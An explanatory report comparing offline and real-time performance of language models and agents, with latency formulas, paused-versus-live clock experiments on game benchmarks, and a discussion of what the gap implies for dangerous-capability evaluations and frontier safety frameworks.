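# Offline and real-time performance of generative models, and what the difference means for dangerous-capability evaluations

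## Offline tests, real-time use and dangerous capabilities

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, speech, images or video. Researchers usually test them offline, which means the model gets the complete input, takes as long as it needs and returns an answer for someone to grade afterwards. But much of their use is in real time. People talk to voice assistants on the phone, read subtitles generated while a lecturer is still speaking, and send out agents (models that act through software) to bid in auctions that close within a minute. A model may do worse in real time than its offline test scores suggest. The size of that gap matters for safety because developers rely heavily on offline tests to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release as it stands.

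The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs competitions in both offline and real-time speech translation. In its *Offline ST track* (2026), participants download finished recordings of business news, television series, scientific talks and call-centre conversations. They run their systems at their own pace and upload a text file, which the organisers score against reference translations. In the simultaneous track, systems must translate from partial input only, so they have to start the German sentence before the English speaker has finished. The organisers rank these entries by quality within a limit on delay. The simultaneous track's test material comes from a subset of the offline track's domains.

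### Streaming, latency and look-ahead

In the offline setting, or batch setting, a model has the whole input before it answers, and nothing changes while it computes. In the streaming setting, input arrives in pieces, and the model must begin its output before the input is complete. Real-time use is any use in which a late answer loses some or all of its value. For example, subtitles lose most of their value if they trail the speaker by half a minute. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a late answer loses all its value. An agent buying a ticket in high demand gains nothing from noticing that seats are available if it clicks after the last one has sold.

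Streaming and real-time use often coincide, but they are separate properties. A program that transcribes an archive tape chunk by chunk is streaming, even if nobody is waiting for the text. An agent that receives a complete screenshot and has only two seconds to act on it is working in real time without streaming. *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (Papi, Polák and colleagues, 2024) reviews 110 papers on live translation and criticizes them for using "streaming", "online", "real-time" and "simultaneous" interchangeably, often without defining any of the terms.

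The same review describes how a live translator works. Audio enters a buffer in short chunks of, for example, half a second. After each chunk, the model drafts a translation of the buffer's contents, and a rule called the policy determines how much of the draft to show the reader and how much to hold until more speech arrives. Look-ahead is how much later input a streaming system waits for before it commits to an output. For example, a German speaker may begin "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern" ("I have the contract yesterday") and end with "unterschrieben" (signed) or "abgelehnt" (rejected), a verb that English puts near the start of the sentence. A system without look-ahead has to guess the verb. Waiting for the end of the sentence avoids the guess but delays the translation.

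Latency is the time between receiving an input and giving a response. Papi and colleagues distinguish two measures of it. Computationally unaware latency counts only the time spent waiting for input, while computationally aware latency also includes the model's computing time. A system on a slow processor can therefore have low latency on the first measure and high latency on the second. The computationally aware measure depends so much on hardware that IWSLT uses it for direct comparisons only between systems that the organisers run themselves.

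### Paused and live clocks

With agents, the main issue is whether the environment keeps running while the model computes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) explains the difference with a sequence in which the environment is in a state, the model writes out some reasoning, and then it takes an action. A paused clock stops the environment during the reasoning, so the action applies to exactly the state the model saw. Under a live clock, the state changes during the reasoning, and an action that was right for the old state may be wrong for the new one.

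Pausing the environment during a test does not distort the result if the real environment would not have changed in the meantime. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* points out that this is true of coding and most computer use, since a folder of source code, for example, stays the same until somebody edits it.

A live clock that runs on actual seconds mixes the model's habits with the speed of the servers behind it. The same model can fail a task on a busy afternoon and pass it at night. Tang and colleagues, who call this arrangement the Wall Clock, therefore add a standardised version, the Token Clock, which charges the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates before acting. If the model generates *n* tokens, its action takes effect after a simulated delay of

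Δt = n / (B × f)

where *f* is the number of screenshots per simulated second and *B* the number of tokens that fit between one screenshot and the next. In their main experiments *f* is 1 and *B* is 64. A model that writes 640 tokens of reasoning thus acts ten simulated seconds late, whatever hardware it runs on, and it misses the screenshots in between.

### Gap and retention

The offline-to-streaming gap is the offline score minus the streaming score on the same task, in percentage points. Retention is the streaming score divided by the offline score. They can rank two systems in opposite orders, as with these invented figures:

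| | Offline score | Streaming score | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 80% |
| System B | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 70% |

System B holds up better in the move to real-time use if measured by the gap, but System A does if measured by retention. Neither measure reflects A's large remaining lead over B in live use. The live score may matter more than either for judging danger, because the victim of a scam call faces what the system can do during the call, even if it would have done much better offline. The same calculations work for agents, with the paused-clock score replacing the offline score and the live-clock score replacing the streaming one.

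Retention makes sense only on a scale where higher is better and zero means no ability, so error rates have to be converted to success rates first. Multiple-choice tests can make retention look too high because guessing earns points. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that falls from 45% to 35% has a retention of 78% even though it has lost half its margin over guessing. Small test sets add noise to both measures. *Realtime-Bench* has 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points in a single run, and a gap of four points could be luck.

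### Three comparisons that look alike

Two scores, one offline and one live, can come from quite different experiments.

A clock comparison keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the timing. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the same models play games with the clock paused, at normal live speed, and at one and a half times and twice that speed. The instructions, legal moves and objectives are identical, but the match is not quite perfect because the time information the agent sees changes with the clock. Speech researchers do something similar when they feed a live stream to a model built for finished recordings. *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models* (2025) describes such a system, based on the speech recogniser Whisper. The model is unchanged, but researchers have to add a policy for when to emit text, and a poor policy will also lower the score.

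A model comparison tests an offline model against a different model that its developer trained for streaming. Some streaming voice models are full duplex, meaning that they can listen and speak at the same time, which an ordinary text model cannot do. The streaming model may also be smaller than its offline counterpart, or a generation older. If the voice model scores 20 points lower, a customer can see how much ability they would lose by choosing it, but researchers can't determine how much of the gap comes from having to respond in real time.

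A product comparison tests whole systems, including their tools. Many products use delegation, in which a fast model hands a hard question to a slower, stronger one while the interaction continues. A product with delegation can lose less performance in real time than the fast model would alone. Tools can affect scores so much that they hide the effect of timing, so *LiveCraft* (2026), a test of agents in a game world of mining and crafting, varies the two separately. Its interfaces range from the bare screen with keyboard and mouse to "macro" tools that carry out whole routines and expose information hidden from an ordinary player. If one agent had the macro tools and a live clock, and another had the bare screen and a paused clock, comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of the clock. Product comparisons are therefore the worst guide to causes, though they come closest to testing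 what a user, or a criminal, actually has.

Each result in the sections below carries one of these labels: clock comparison, model comparison or product comparison.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack or mass manipulation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a skill as dangerous if it substantially reduces an obstacle between a plausible attacker and the harm. Fluent propaganda, for instance, is of limited use to someone who has no audience. Testers therefore have to specify who would use the model, for what, and what that person could already do without it.

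Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have committed to add safeguards or hold back release. Safeguards are measures, such as content filters, meant to stop a capability from being misused. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, this requirement also covers the model's development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI first used the "Critical" level in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI delayed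 parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Companies differ in how firmly a threshold commits them to act. Anthropic's policy once implied that the company would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version dropped the pause, kept capability thresholds and some firm commitments, and added regular public Risk Reports.

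All of this depends on the test detecting the abilities a model has. Elicitation is the effort (prompts, tools, training, computing time) put into getting a model's best performance in a test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) stress in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a security benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2024 entry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means generating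 several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of having seriously underrated its models was low.

Best-of-N sampling also shows why good elicitation conflicts with live timing. A tester with no time limit can generate a hundred answers and pick the best, but a listener on a phone call hears the model's first answer.

Most dangerous-capability evaluations are offline for practical reasons as well. Evaluators can give every new model the same files, which keeps scores comparable, whereas a human conversation partner behaves differently from one test to the next. Offline tests need no live volunteers or reserved servers, and hundreds of tasks can run in parallel overnight. Grading is easier because a program can check a finished answer against a key, or run a piece of attack code to see whether it works. Offline tests also reproduce some threats well, such as an attacker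 who leaves a model running all weekend to search downloaded software for a flaw.

For threats that do require a model to act in real time, the usual defence of offline testing is the upper-bound argument, which claims that a strong offline test covers real-time use because a model can do no better under time pressure. This argument compares two scores of the same model, so it does not solve the problem Barnett and Thiergart raise, that no test sets a ceiling on what a model can do. A model could perform worse in an offline test with poor elicitation than in a well-built live product.

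This raises two questions. How often, and by how much, do models perform worse in real time than offline? And should dangerous-capability evaluations impose the timing of real use, and if so, for which risks? Answering the first does not settle the second, because even if the loss is large and offline tests overstate the danger of some live uses, a cautious developer may accept that overestimate.

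## Why a running clock costs performance

A model working in real time has four handicaps that offline tests remove. It lacks input that has yet to arrive, it has less time to compute, the situation may have changed by the time it acts, and it cannot take back what it has already said or done. Most live tasks combine several of these handicaps, though researchers have built tests that isolate some of them.

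### Four causes

Later input can change the meaning of earlier input, as the verb at the end of a German sentence does. If a caller says "Cancel my appointment on Tuesday, no, sorry, Thursday", a voice assistant that acts at the first pause cancels the wrong appointment. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests the effect of missing later input almost in isolation. Its agents follow several weeks of replayed real events and commit to answers along the way. A simulated clock releases only the information that was visible by each date, but it does not count computing time, because the agents act so rarely. Missing input is a difference between offline and streaming tests, but not between a paused clock and a live one, since an agent cannot see the future under either.

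A model that must answer live also has less time to compute. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects game-playing agents that use tree search, a method that simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move. More simulations produced better moves but took longer. In the paper's timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the board doesn't change while the agent plans, so the plan doesn't go out of date, but the agent's own clock runs down, as in speed chess.

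A language model that runs out of time partway through its reasoning may have nothing to return, whereas a tree search can stop at any point and return the best move so far. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* shows this in Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. With the clock paused, the agent finishes its reasoning, moves up and survives. The live game advances after a set number of tokens, which cuts off the same reasoning before it produces an action. Tang and colleagues describe a similar failure in Gomoku (five in a row), where each move had a ten-second limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates, and took 12.5 seconds on its first move.

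If the model does answer, its observation may be out of date by the time its action takes effect. In a game of Snake from *The World Won't Wait*, the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. Turning left was safe in the position the model saw, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer "left". By then the snake had moved down a square, and the turn took it into a deadly decoy.

The model's computing time is only part of this delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) divides the delay into the time needed to observe the state, compute the action and apply it. *The World Won't Wait* records "action age", the time from the observation until the action takes effect, separately from response latency, because an answer that is ready may not take effect until the next step of the game.

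Movement on the screen does not by itself make an observation outdated. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used AI agents to build 100 small visual games that test real-time ability. They told the agents that decorative motion or a countdown was not enough. A game qualified only if changes between observation and action could make the action less useful. In one game, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving.

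Finally, live output is hard to revise. An offline model can write a draft and fix its mistakes before anyone reads the answer, whereas a voice assistant can only correct itself aloud, after the listener has heard the error. Staying silent until the answer is ready is also a problem, because a caller notices a six-second pause.

Agents in games have the same problem, because the game continues whether or not they have decided what to do. In *The World Won't Wait*, the previous command stays active, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy while the model considers whether to jump. Muppidi and colleagues let a quick "reflex" policy play until the planner has finished. The planner's move then has to start from the position the reflex policy has reached.

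Reducing one handicap can make another worse. A model that waits for more input or computes for longer makes a better-informed decision, but in a changing environment that decision is also more out of date by the time the model acts.

### The latency formula

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, put this into a formula. At time *t* the agent receives an observation. It computes for Δ seconds and then sends an action *a*, which it has chosen from its context *c*(*t*), meaning everything it has seen and done up to *t*. In a static task such as writing code, the total reward is

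r = Σ R(a | c(t))

where *R* scores each action against the information the agent had, and the delay makes no difference. In a changing environment the total reward is

r = Σ R(a | E(t + Δ))

where *E*(*t* + Δ) is the state of the environment once the latency has passed. The agent chooses from the observation at *t*, but its reward depends on the state at *t* + Δ.

All four causes fit this formula. The context stops at *t*, so later input is missing. A small Δ leaves little time for computation, while a large Δ gives the state more time to change between the agent's observation and its action. The sum includes every action the agent sends, even those it would withdraw if it could.

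Kang and colleagues also found that the best value of Δ depends on the task. In the fighting game Street Fighter, the 3-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model did better than both the faster 1.5-billion version and the slower 7-billion one. In a simulation of high-frequency stock trading, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, earned the most once the researchers had compressed it slightly to speed it up. Speeding up the 7-billion model only increased its losses, because it made bad trades sooner.

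To use the formula in a test, evaluators need a way to make the environment advance. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, do this in a simulator where agents rescue objects from fire, flood and wind. After each decision, the simulator advances by

F = ⌈latency × frame rate⌉

frames, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so a decision that takes 2.51 seconds costs 76 frames (75.3 rounded up). The agent stands still for those frames while the fire spreads, and only then does its action begin. Zheng and colleagues argue that simulators that freeze during this time overrate slow planners. Because their rule counts actual seconds, the result depends on server speed, as it does with the Wall Clock.

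Faster or more plentiful hardware removes some of the loss. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) splits the total loss into three terms. The first comes from learning by trial and error and would exist without a clock. The second comes from inaction, when the agent runs on a default behaviour while the model computes. The third comes from delay, when the agent acts on old observations.

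Running several copies of the model at staggered times can eliminate inaction. Six copies of a model that needs three seconds can together act every half second. But each of those actions still rests on an observation that is three seconds old, so the delay term remains. In the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

1 − p^k

where *k* is the number of steps the environment takes while the model computes, and *p* is the chance of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. If the environment is fully predictable, *p* is 1 and the delay costs nothing, because the agent can work out in advance where everything will be. If *p* is 0.95 and the computation lasts ten steps, the expression is already 0.40.

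Training can't always make up for delay. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) proves that in some environments every delayed agent performs worse than the best undelayed agent by at least a certain amount.

### Streaming perception

The practice of scoring a system's output against the world as it is when the output arrives comes from computer vision. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) applied it to object detectors, programs that draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in an image. An offline test compares the boxes for a frame with that frame, but on the road the cars have moved by the time the detector finishes.

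Li and colleagues therefore played driving videos to the detectors at 30 frames per second. For every frame, their program compared the newest boxes the detector had completed with the true positions at that moment. If no new boxes were ready, it used the old ones again. A 2017 contest for object-tracking software had already used this rule, and Li and colleagues extended it to any task that systems normally perform on single images.

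On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 100, an accurate detector scored 38.0 offline and 6.2 on the live stream, or 16% of its offline score. It took 700 milliseconds to process each image, during which 21 video frames passed. A detector that almost kept pace with the video scored only 5.5 because it was so inaccurate. The best untuned detector, which scored 10.6, was between the two in speed, at 78 milliseconds per image.

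Much of the recovery came from forecasting, or estimating each object's current position from its past movement. Forecasting, together with better scheduling and tuning, raised the score to 17.8. Li and colleagues then simulated an unlimited number of graphics chips, and the score rose to 20.3, still about 18 points below the offline result. Extra chips let the system work on more frames at once, but each frame still takes just as long. Riemer and colleagues later derived the same limit for staggered copies.

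The study also found that a detector sometimes does better by waiting for the next frame. Suppose it needs 1.7 frame intervals per image. It starts on frame 0 and finishes at 1.7, when frame 1 is the newest available. If it starts on frame 1 immediately, it finishes at 3.4, in time for the check at frame 4. If it waits for frame 2, it finishes at 3.7, still in time for that check, with information that is one frame newer.

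*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the method to systems that locate objects in three dimensions. The tests of language-model agents above apply the same principle to actions.

### When a faster, weaker model wins

An invented example shows how accuracy and speed together affect performance. A slow model takes 3 seconds to choose an action and is right 90% of the time, while a fast model takes half a second and is right 60% of the time. The right action changes at random moments, on average *r* times per second, and an outdated action always fails.

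An action succeeds if the model chose correctly and nothing changed while it was computing. The chance of no change in *L* seconds is e^(−rL), so a model with offline accuracy *q* has a live score of

q × e^(−rL)

At *r* = 0.2, or one change every five seconds on average, the slow model scores 0.9 × e^(−0.6), about 49%. The fast model scores 0.6 × e^(−0.1), about 54%, and is now ahead. To find the crossover, set the two scores equal:

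0.9 × e^(−3r) = 0.6 × e^(−0.5r)

Dividing both sides by 0.6 × e^(−3r) gives 1.5 = e^(2.5r), so *r* = ln(1.5) / 2.5, or about 0.16. The slow model is better if the right action changes less often than about once every six seconds; otherwise, the fast model is better.

| Changes per second (*r*) | Slow model, live | Fast model, live |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (paused clock) | 90% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 59% |
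| 0.1 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.16 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 47% |
| 1 | 4% | 36% |

In general, the crossover is the logarithm of the ratio of the two accuracies, divided by the difference in latency. If better hardware halved the slow model's latency to 1.5 seconds, the crossover would move from 0.16 to about 0.41. Retention in this example is e^(−rL), so it depends on speed, not accuracy. At *r* = 0.2, it is 55% for the slow model and 90% for the fast one. Actual tests have produced such reversals. In *The World Won't Wait*, for example, a reasoning model led a faster one in most games when the clock was stopped, but lost that lead when it ran.

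In real tasks, the loss may be smaller than in the example because an outdated action can still be good enough or the model can predict the change. The loss is larger when a task needs several correct actions in a row. With five actions at *r* = 0.2, the slow model's success rate falls from 59% with a paused clock to 3% with a live one.

Performance also need not fall gradually as the delay grows. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) constructs an environment in which a delay of *d* steps causes no loss, but a delay of *d* + 1 steps causes a substantial one. The environment gives a reward at only one moment, and with the longer delay the agent has to guess.

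### Deriving the upper-bound argument

The upper-bound argument rests on the fact that a paused agent can imitate a live one.

Suppose the live agent sees the screen at time *t* and computes for *L* seconds, while the environment runs on under some default behaviour, such as standing still. Its action takes effect at *t* + *L*. A paused agent can look at the same screen and do the same computation while the clock is stopped. It then issues a "wait" command for *L* seconds, ignores whatever new things it sees, and carries out the action it had already chosen. Both agents have now done the same things at the same moments, so on average they get the same score. Because the paused agent can copy any live strategy in this way,

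best paused score ≥ best live score

The paused agent can often do better than the copy by looking at the new screen before it acts. The same reasoning applies to streaming, because a model with a complete recording can go through it piece by piece and ignore the parts it hasn't reached.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that have exactly one time step to choose each action. They prove that acting in real time is equivalent to taking turns with an environment whose state also includes the pending action, which the agent has chosen but not yet carried out. Both produce the same sequences of events with the same probabilities.

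The inequality compares the best possible scores, but a test measures whatever strategy the model used, so a model can score higher live than paused without contradicting the inequality. One model did so in one of the six games in *The World Won't Wait*, as did two almost instantaneous agents in the fire scenes of Zheng and colleagues, by two or three points out of 100. Differences that small may be due to chance. The inequality also doesn't show how close the two scores are. In the example above, with one change per second, it implies only that the slow model can score at most 90%, while its actual score is 4%.

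### Conditions of the argument

The derivation assumes that the paused and live agents have the same weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), tools, task, channel and elicitation. An offline test may violate any of these assumptions.

A text model's offline score is not an upper bound on the performance of a separately trained voice model, because the two have different weights and the voice model may have been trained on recorded conversations that the text model was not. The voice model may well be weaker, but evaluators would have to test it to find out.

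Tools can offset much of a model's slowness. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write code, its pass rate on their live games rose from 9% to 31%. In the game with the moving keyboard, its script found the keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Astra's live score stayed below the supposed ceiling, the 75% it scored without code when the clock was paused. If a model had scored only 20% in that paused test, the same help could have taken its live score above the ceiling.

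The task can change in less obvious ways. The paused agent can copy the live agent's timing only if its "wait" command is precise enough. If the paused environment moves only in one-second steps, the agent cannot click after a fifth of a second. Conversations are even harder to match. An offline test might ask a model to write a persuasive message, while a model in a live conversation hears objections and can respond to them. The offline model cannot imitate the live one because it never receives those objections.

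The channel is the medium through which the model acts, such as text or speech. A written script has no tone of voice, and its author cannot interrupt. If a caller's tone is what convinces the victim, a high or low score for the script is weak evidence of how well the call would work.

Elicitation is unequal if someone has prepared the live system more thoroughly than the evaluators prepared theirs. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* trains agents on games that keep running and increases the time pressure during training. In *The World Won't Wait*, written instructions from a slower model raised a fast agent's average live score by almost 80% without any change to model weights. A test that allows one attempt per task may also understate what the same model achieves in use. A fraud ring, for example, can place thousands of calls and profit if a few succeed.

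## Experiments that change only the clock

The clearest evidence that time pressure lowers a model's performance comes from games, because researchers can pause or slow a game without changing its rules. If a model does worse when the same game runs faster, the speed is the likely cause.

### Slowing a game by degrees

Aggarwal and Welleck gave all 100 games in Gym-Anything-RT a common speed control. At a slowdown of 16, every timer and animation runs at a sixteenth of its normal rate, while the model, its mouse and its screenshots work at their usual speed. In the paused setting, the game advances for 80 to 800 milliseconds, depending on the game, then freezes until the model acts. The model sees only screenshots and has 100 steps to finish, and each step can contain several mouse and keyboard actions. In timing tests, the median delay between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot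 was under 50 milliseconds, so almost all the delay in a live run comes from the model.

The main test ran GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, on the hardest version of each game at five speeds. Agents of this kind often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, so the middle column shows how much game time passes in ten seconds.

| Speed of the game | Game time lost per ten-second answer | Astra's pass rate |
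|---|---|---|
| Live | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | none | 75% |

The gap between the paused and live clocks is 66 points, and retention is 12%. The speeds in between make this clock comparison more convincing than two scores alone would. A software fault in the live mode, for example, would not explain why the pass rate rises with each slowdown. Astra wrote and checked the games it was later tested on, which might inflate its scores relative to other models', but that can't explain why it does better when the same game runs more slowly.

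Astra passed only eight more times out of 100 when the games ran four times slower. Its largest single gain, 31 points, came when the slowdown increased from 4 to 16 times, which cut the game time lost per answer from a few seconds to well under one second.

The last step, from 64 times slower to paused, is harder to interpret. Astra gained another 18 points, although at 64 times slower only a sixth of a second passed in the environment during a ten-second answer. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks remain difficult as long as anything keeps moving. But some of the gain may come from what the model sees, because a live run returns one screenshot at a time, while a paused run returns three to six frames in order, which show how things are moving. This problem doesn't affect the rise from 9% to 57%.

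### The same puzzles without the rush

A model might fail a live game because the puzzle is too hard for it at any speed. To check this, Aggarwal and Welleck had an AI agent write a second version of each game, one that requires no quick reactions. In the new version of the moving-keyboard game, the keys stay still while the player decides. In the new version of a cooking game, each item of food reaches the right colour and stays there. The goal, controls, difficulty and available information are the same as in the original, and another agent checked that the two versions differed only in timing.

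| Model | Real-time games | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

Astra failed 91 of the real-time games but only 34 of the counterparts, so most of its real-time failures come from the need to act in time. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed nearly everything in both versions, so the clock could barely lower their scores. Qwen3.8-27B's gap is one point, and its retention is 50% because it passed one real-time game and two counterparts.

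Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, is in between. Over all five difficulty levels, pausing the real-time games to give it unlimited time to think raised its pass rate from 6% to 30%. Its pass rate was 14 to 27 points higher on the counterparts than on the real-time games at every level, including the easiest (35% against 15%). Researchers who tested only weak models could conclude that timing hardly matters, which would be wrong for the strongest models, the main focus of dangerous-capability evaluations.

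The counterparts do not remove every effect of time. In 82 of them, at some difficulty level, the player still has to follow something that changes, such as a sequence or a movement. Pausing raised Luna's pass rate on counterparts of this kind from 20% to 31%. The remaining effects of time may explain why Astra scored lower on the counterparts (66%) than on the paused originals (75%), though the extra frames could have helped here too.

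### Why more reasoning barely helps live

Most current models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. In the live games, Astra passed 8% at low effort and 9% at the highest, a difference of one game. With the games slowed 64 times, its pass rate was 42% at low effort and 57% at the highest, and with the clock paused it was 58% and 75%. Extra reasoning improves decisions but delays them, and at full speed the delay cancels nearly all of the benefit. Going from low effort to the highest raised the average length of a live attempt from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes and the cost from $2.76 to $4.50.

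Tang and colleagues found more uneven effects when they ran six models at low and high effort on their 50 web tasks and games. Higher effort improved all six models with the clock paused. Under the live clock, it cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 16% to 8%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a Google model designed for live conversation, rose from 6% to 8%, a difference of one task. Under the Token Clock, which counts generated tokens instead of seconds, higher effort lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised that of the Chinese model Kimi-K3 from 24% to 36%. More reasoning can therefore improve performance under time pressure, so an evaluator has to try several settings to find a model's best live score.

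In the same study, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort each completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused. Live, they completed 14% and 24%, or 20% and 34% of their paused scores. Under the Token Clock, which removes the effect of server speed, they completed 30% and 34%. Slow servers therefore cause at least part of the loss in the live runs, but most of it remains under the Token Clock.

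Tang and colleagues also had an AI judge read 2,326 failed live runs and assign each a main cause. It attributed 41% to timing: 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting or waiting at the wrong moment, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. Most of the others were unfinished attempts or errors in operating the interface. The paused runs are better evidence of cause than these labels, because they test whether a model acts correctly when given more time, which a judge can't tell from seeing a wrong click. The failed runs also came from all 12 models in the study, some of which would have failed many of the tasks however much time they had.

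### When the stronger model loses its lead

A running clock can also change which of two models performs better. *The World Won't Wait* tests this with its own, similarly named benchmark, RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game. Models receive the state of the game as text and choose from a list of legal actions. A model scores 100 if it reaches a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, and earns partial credit for partial progress.

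For the clock comparison, *The World Won't Wait* used ten tasks of each type and two models. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, averaged 19 seconds per answer in the live games. Jev is a decision model, which picks from the options it is given without writing text, and took about half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
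| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol scored higher than Jev in five of the six games when the clock was paused, but lower in all six when it ran. Its retention was 3%, compared with 48% for Jev. GPT-6.1-sol answered too slowly for live play. In Snake, its median answer took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times. In the example described earlier, an answer that took 824 milliseconds was already too late. The model collected about 36 pieces of food per game of Snake with the clock paused, but its live score corresponds to one piece in ten games.

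Speeding the games up further did not change GPT-6.1-sol's score, which was already close to zero. Jev's score fell from 13.5 at normal speed to 10.9 at one and a half times that speed and 6.6 at double speed. The exception was Bird, where Jev scored about the same paused, live and at one and a half times normal speed. *The World Won't Wait* suggests this may be because the model chooses a whole schedule of wing flaps in that game, and the schedule keeps running while the model works on the next one, but the paper did not test this separately.

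Being fast was not enough to do well. Across 13 models, the best live average was 16.6, and the smallest model, which answered in 0.4 seconds, scored 4.4. These scores don't isolate the effect of speed, because the models differ in many other ways.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows at what time pressure the lead changes. Its Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road; a version of Snake in which the food disappears after a while; and Overcooked, in which the player prepares soup with a scripted partner. The game advances one step each time the model generates a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. If no action is ready, the player continues in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

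They compared two agents from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The planning agent uses the reasoning model R1, which thinks for as long as it needs and then returns a series of moves. The reactive agent uses V3, which does not reason at length and returns one move per step. Each agent played each game 32 times per setting. These are the average scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1:

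| Tokens per game step | Approximate time per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The planning agent's decline shows the effect of changing the clock, whereas the difference between the two agents shows the effect of changing the model. The Gym has no fully paused setting, so the planning agent's 0.92 only approximates a paused score. The reactive agent's score stays constant as the clock changes because its answers always fit into a step. However, with 8,000 tokens per step, its average fell from 0.89 in the easy versions of the games to 0.15 in the hard ones.

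The times in the second column are based on the speed of DeepSeek's servers, which needed about 0.047 seconds per token. So at the highest pressure, the planning agent failed in games that made one move every three minutes. A model can lose performance in real time even on a slow task, if the model is slower than the task. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test in actual seconds, with about six minutes per step, the planning agent scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in Overcooked.

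The three games became harder at different rates. When the step shrank from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens, the planning agent's score in Snake dropped from 0.96 to 0.40, while it scored a perfect 1.00 in Overcooked. In Snake, the food may be gone by the time the plan is ready, whereas a plan for making soup in Overcooked still works after a delay. The score of a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the hard versions with reasoning on, also fell from about 0.81 to almost zero between the lowest and highest time pressure, so the result is not specific to R1.

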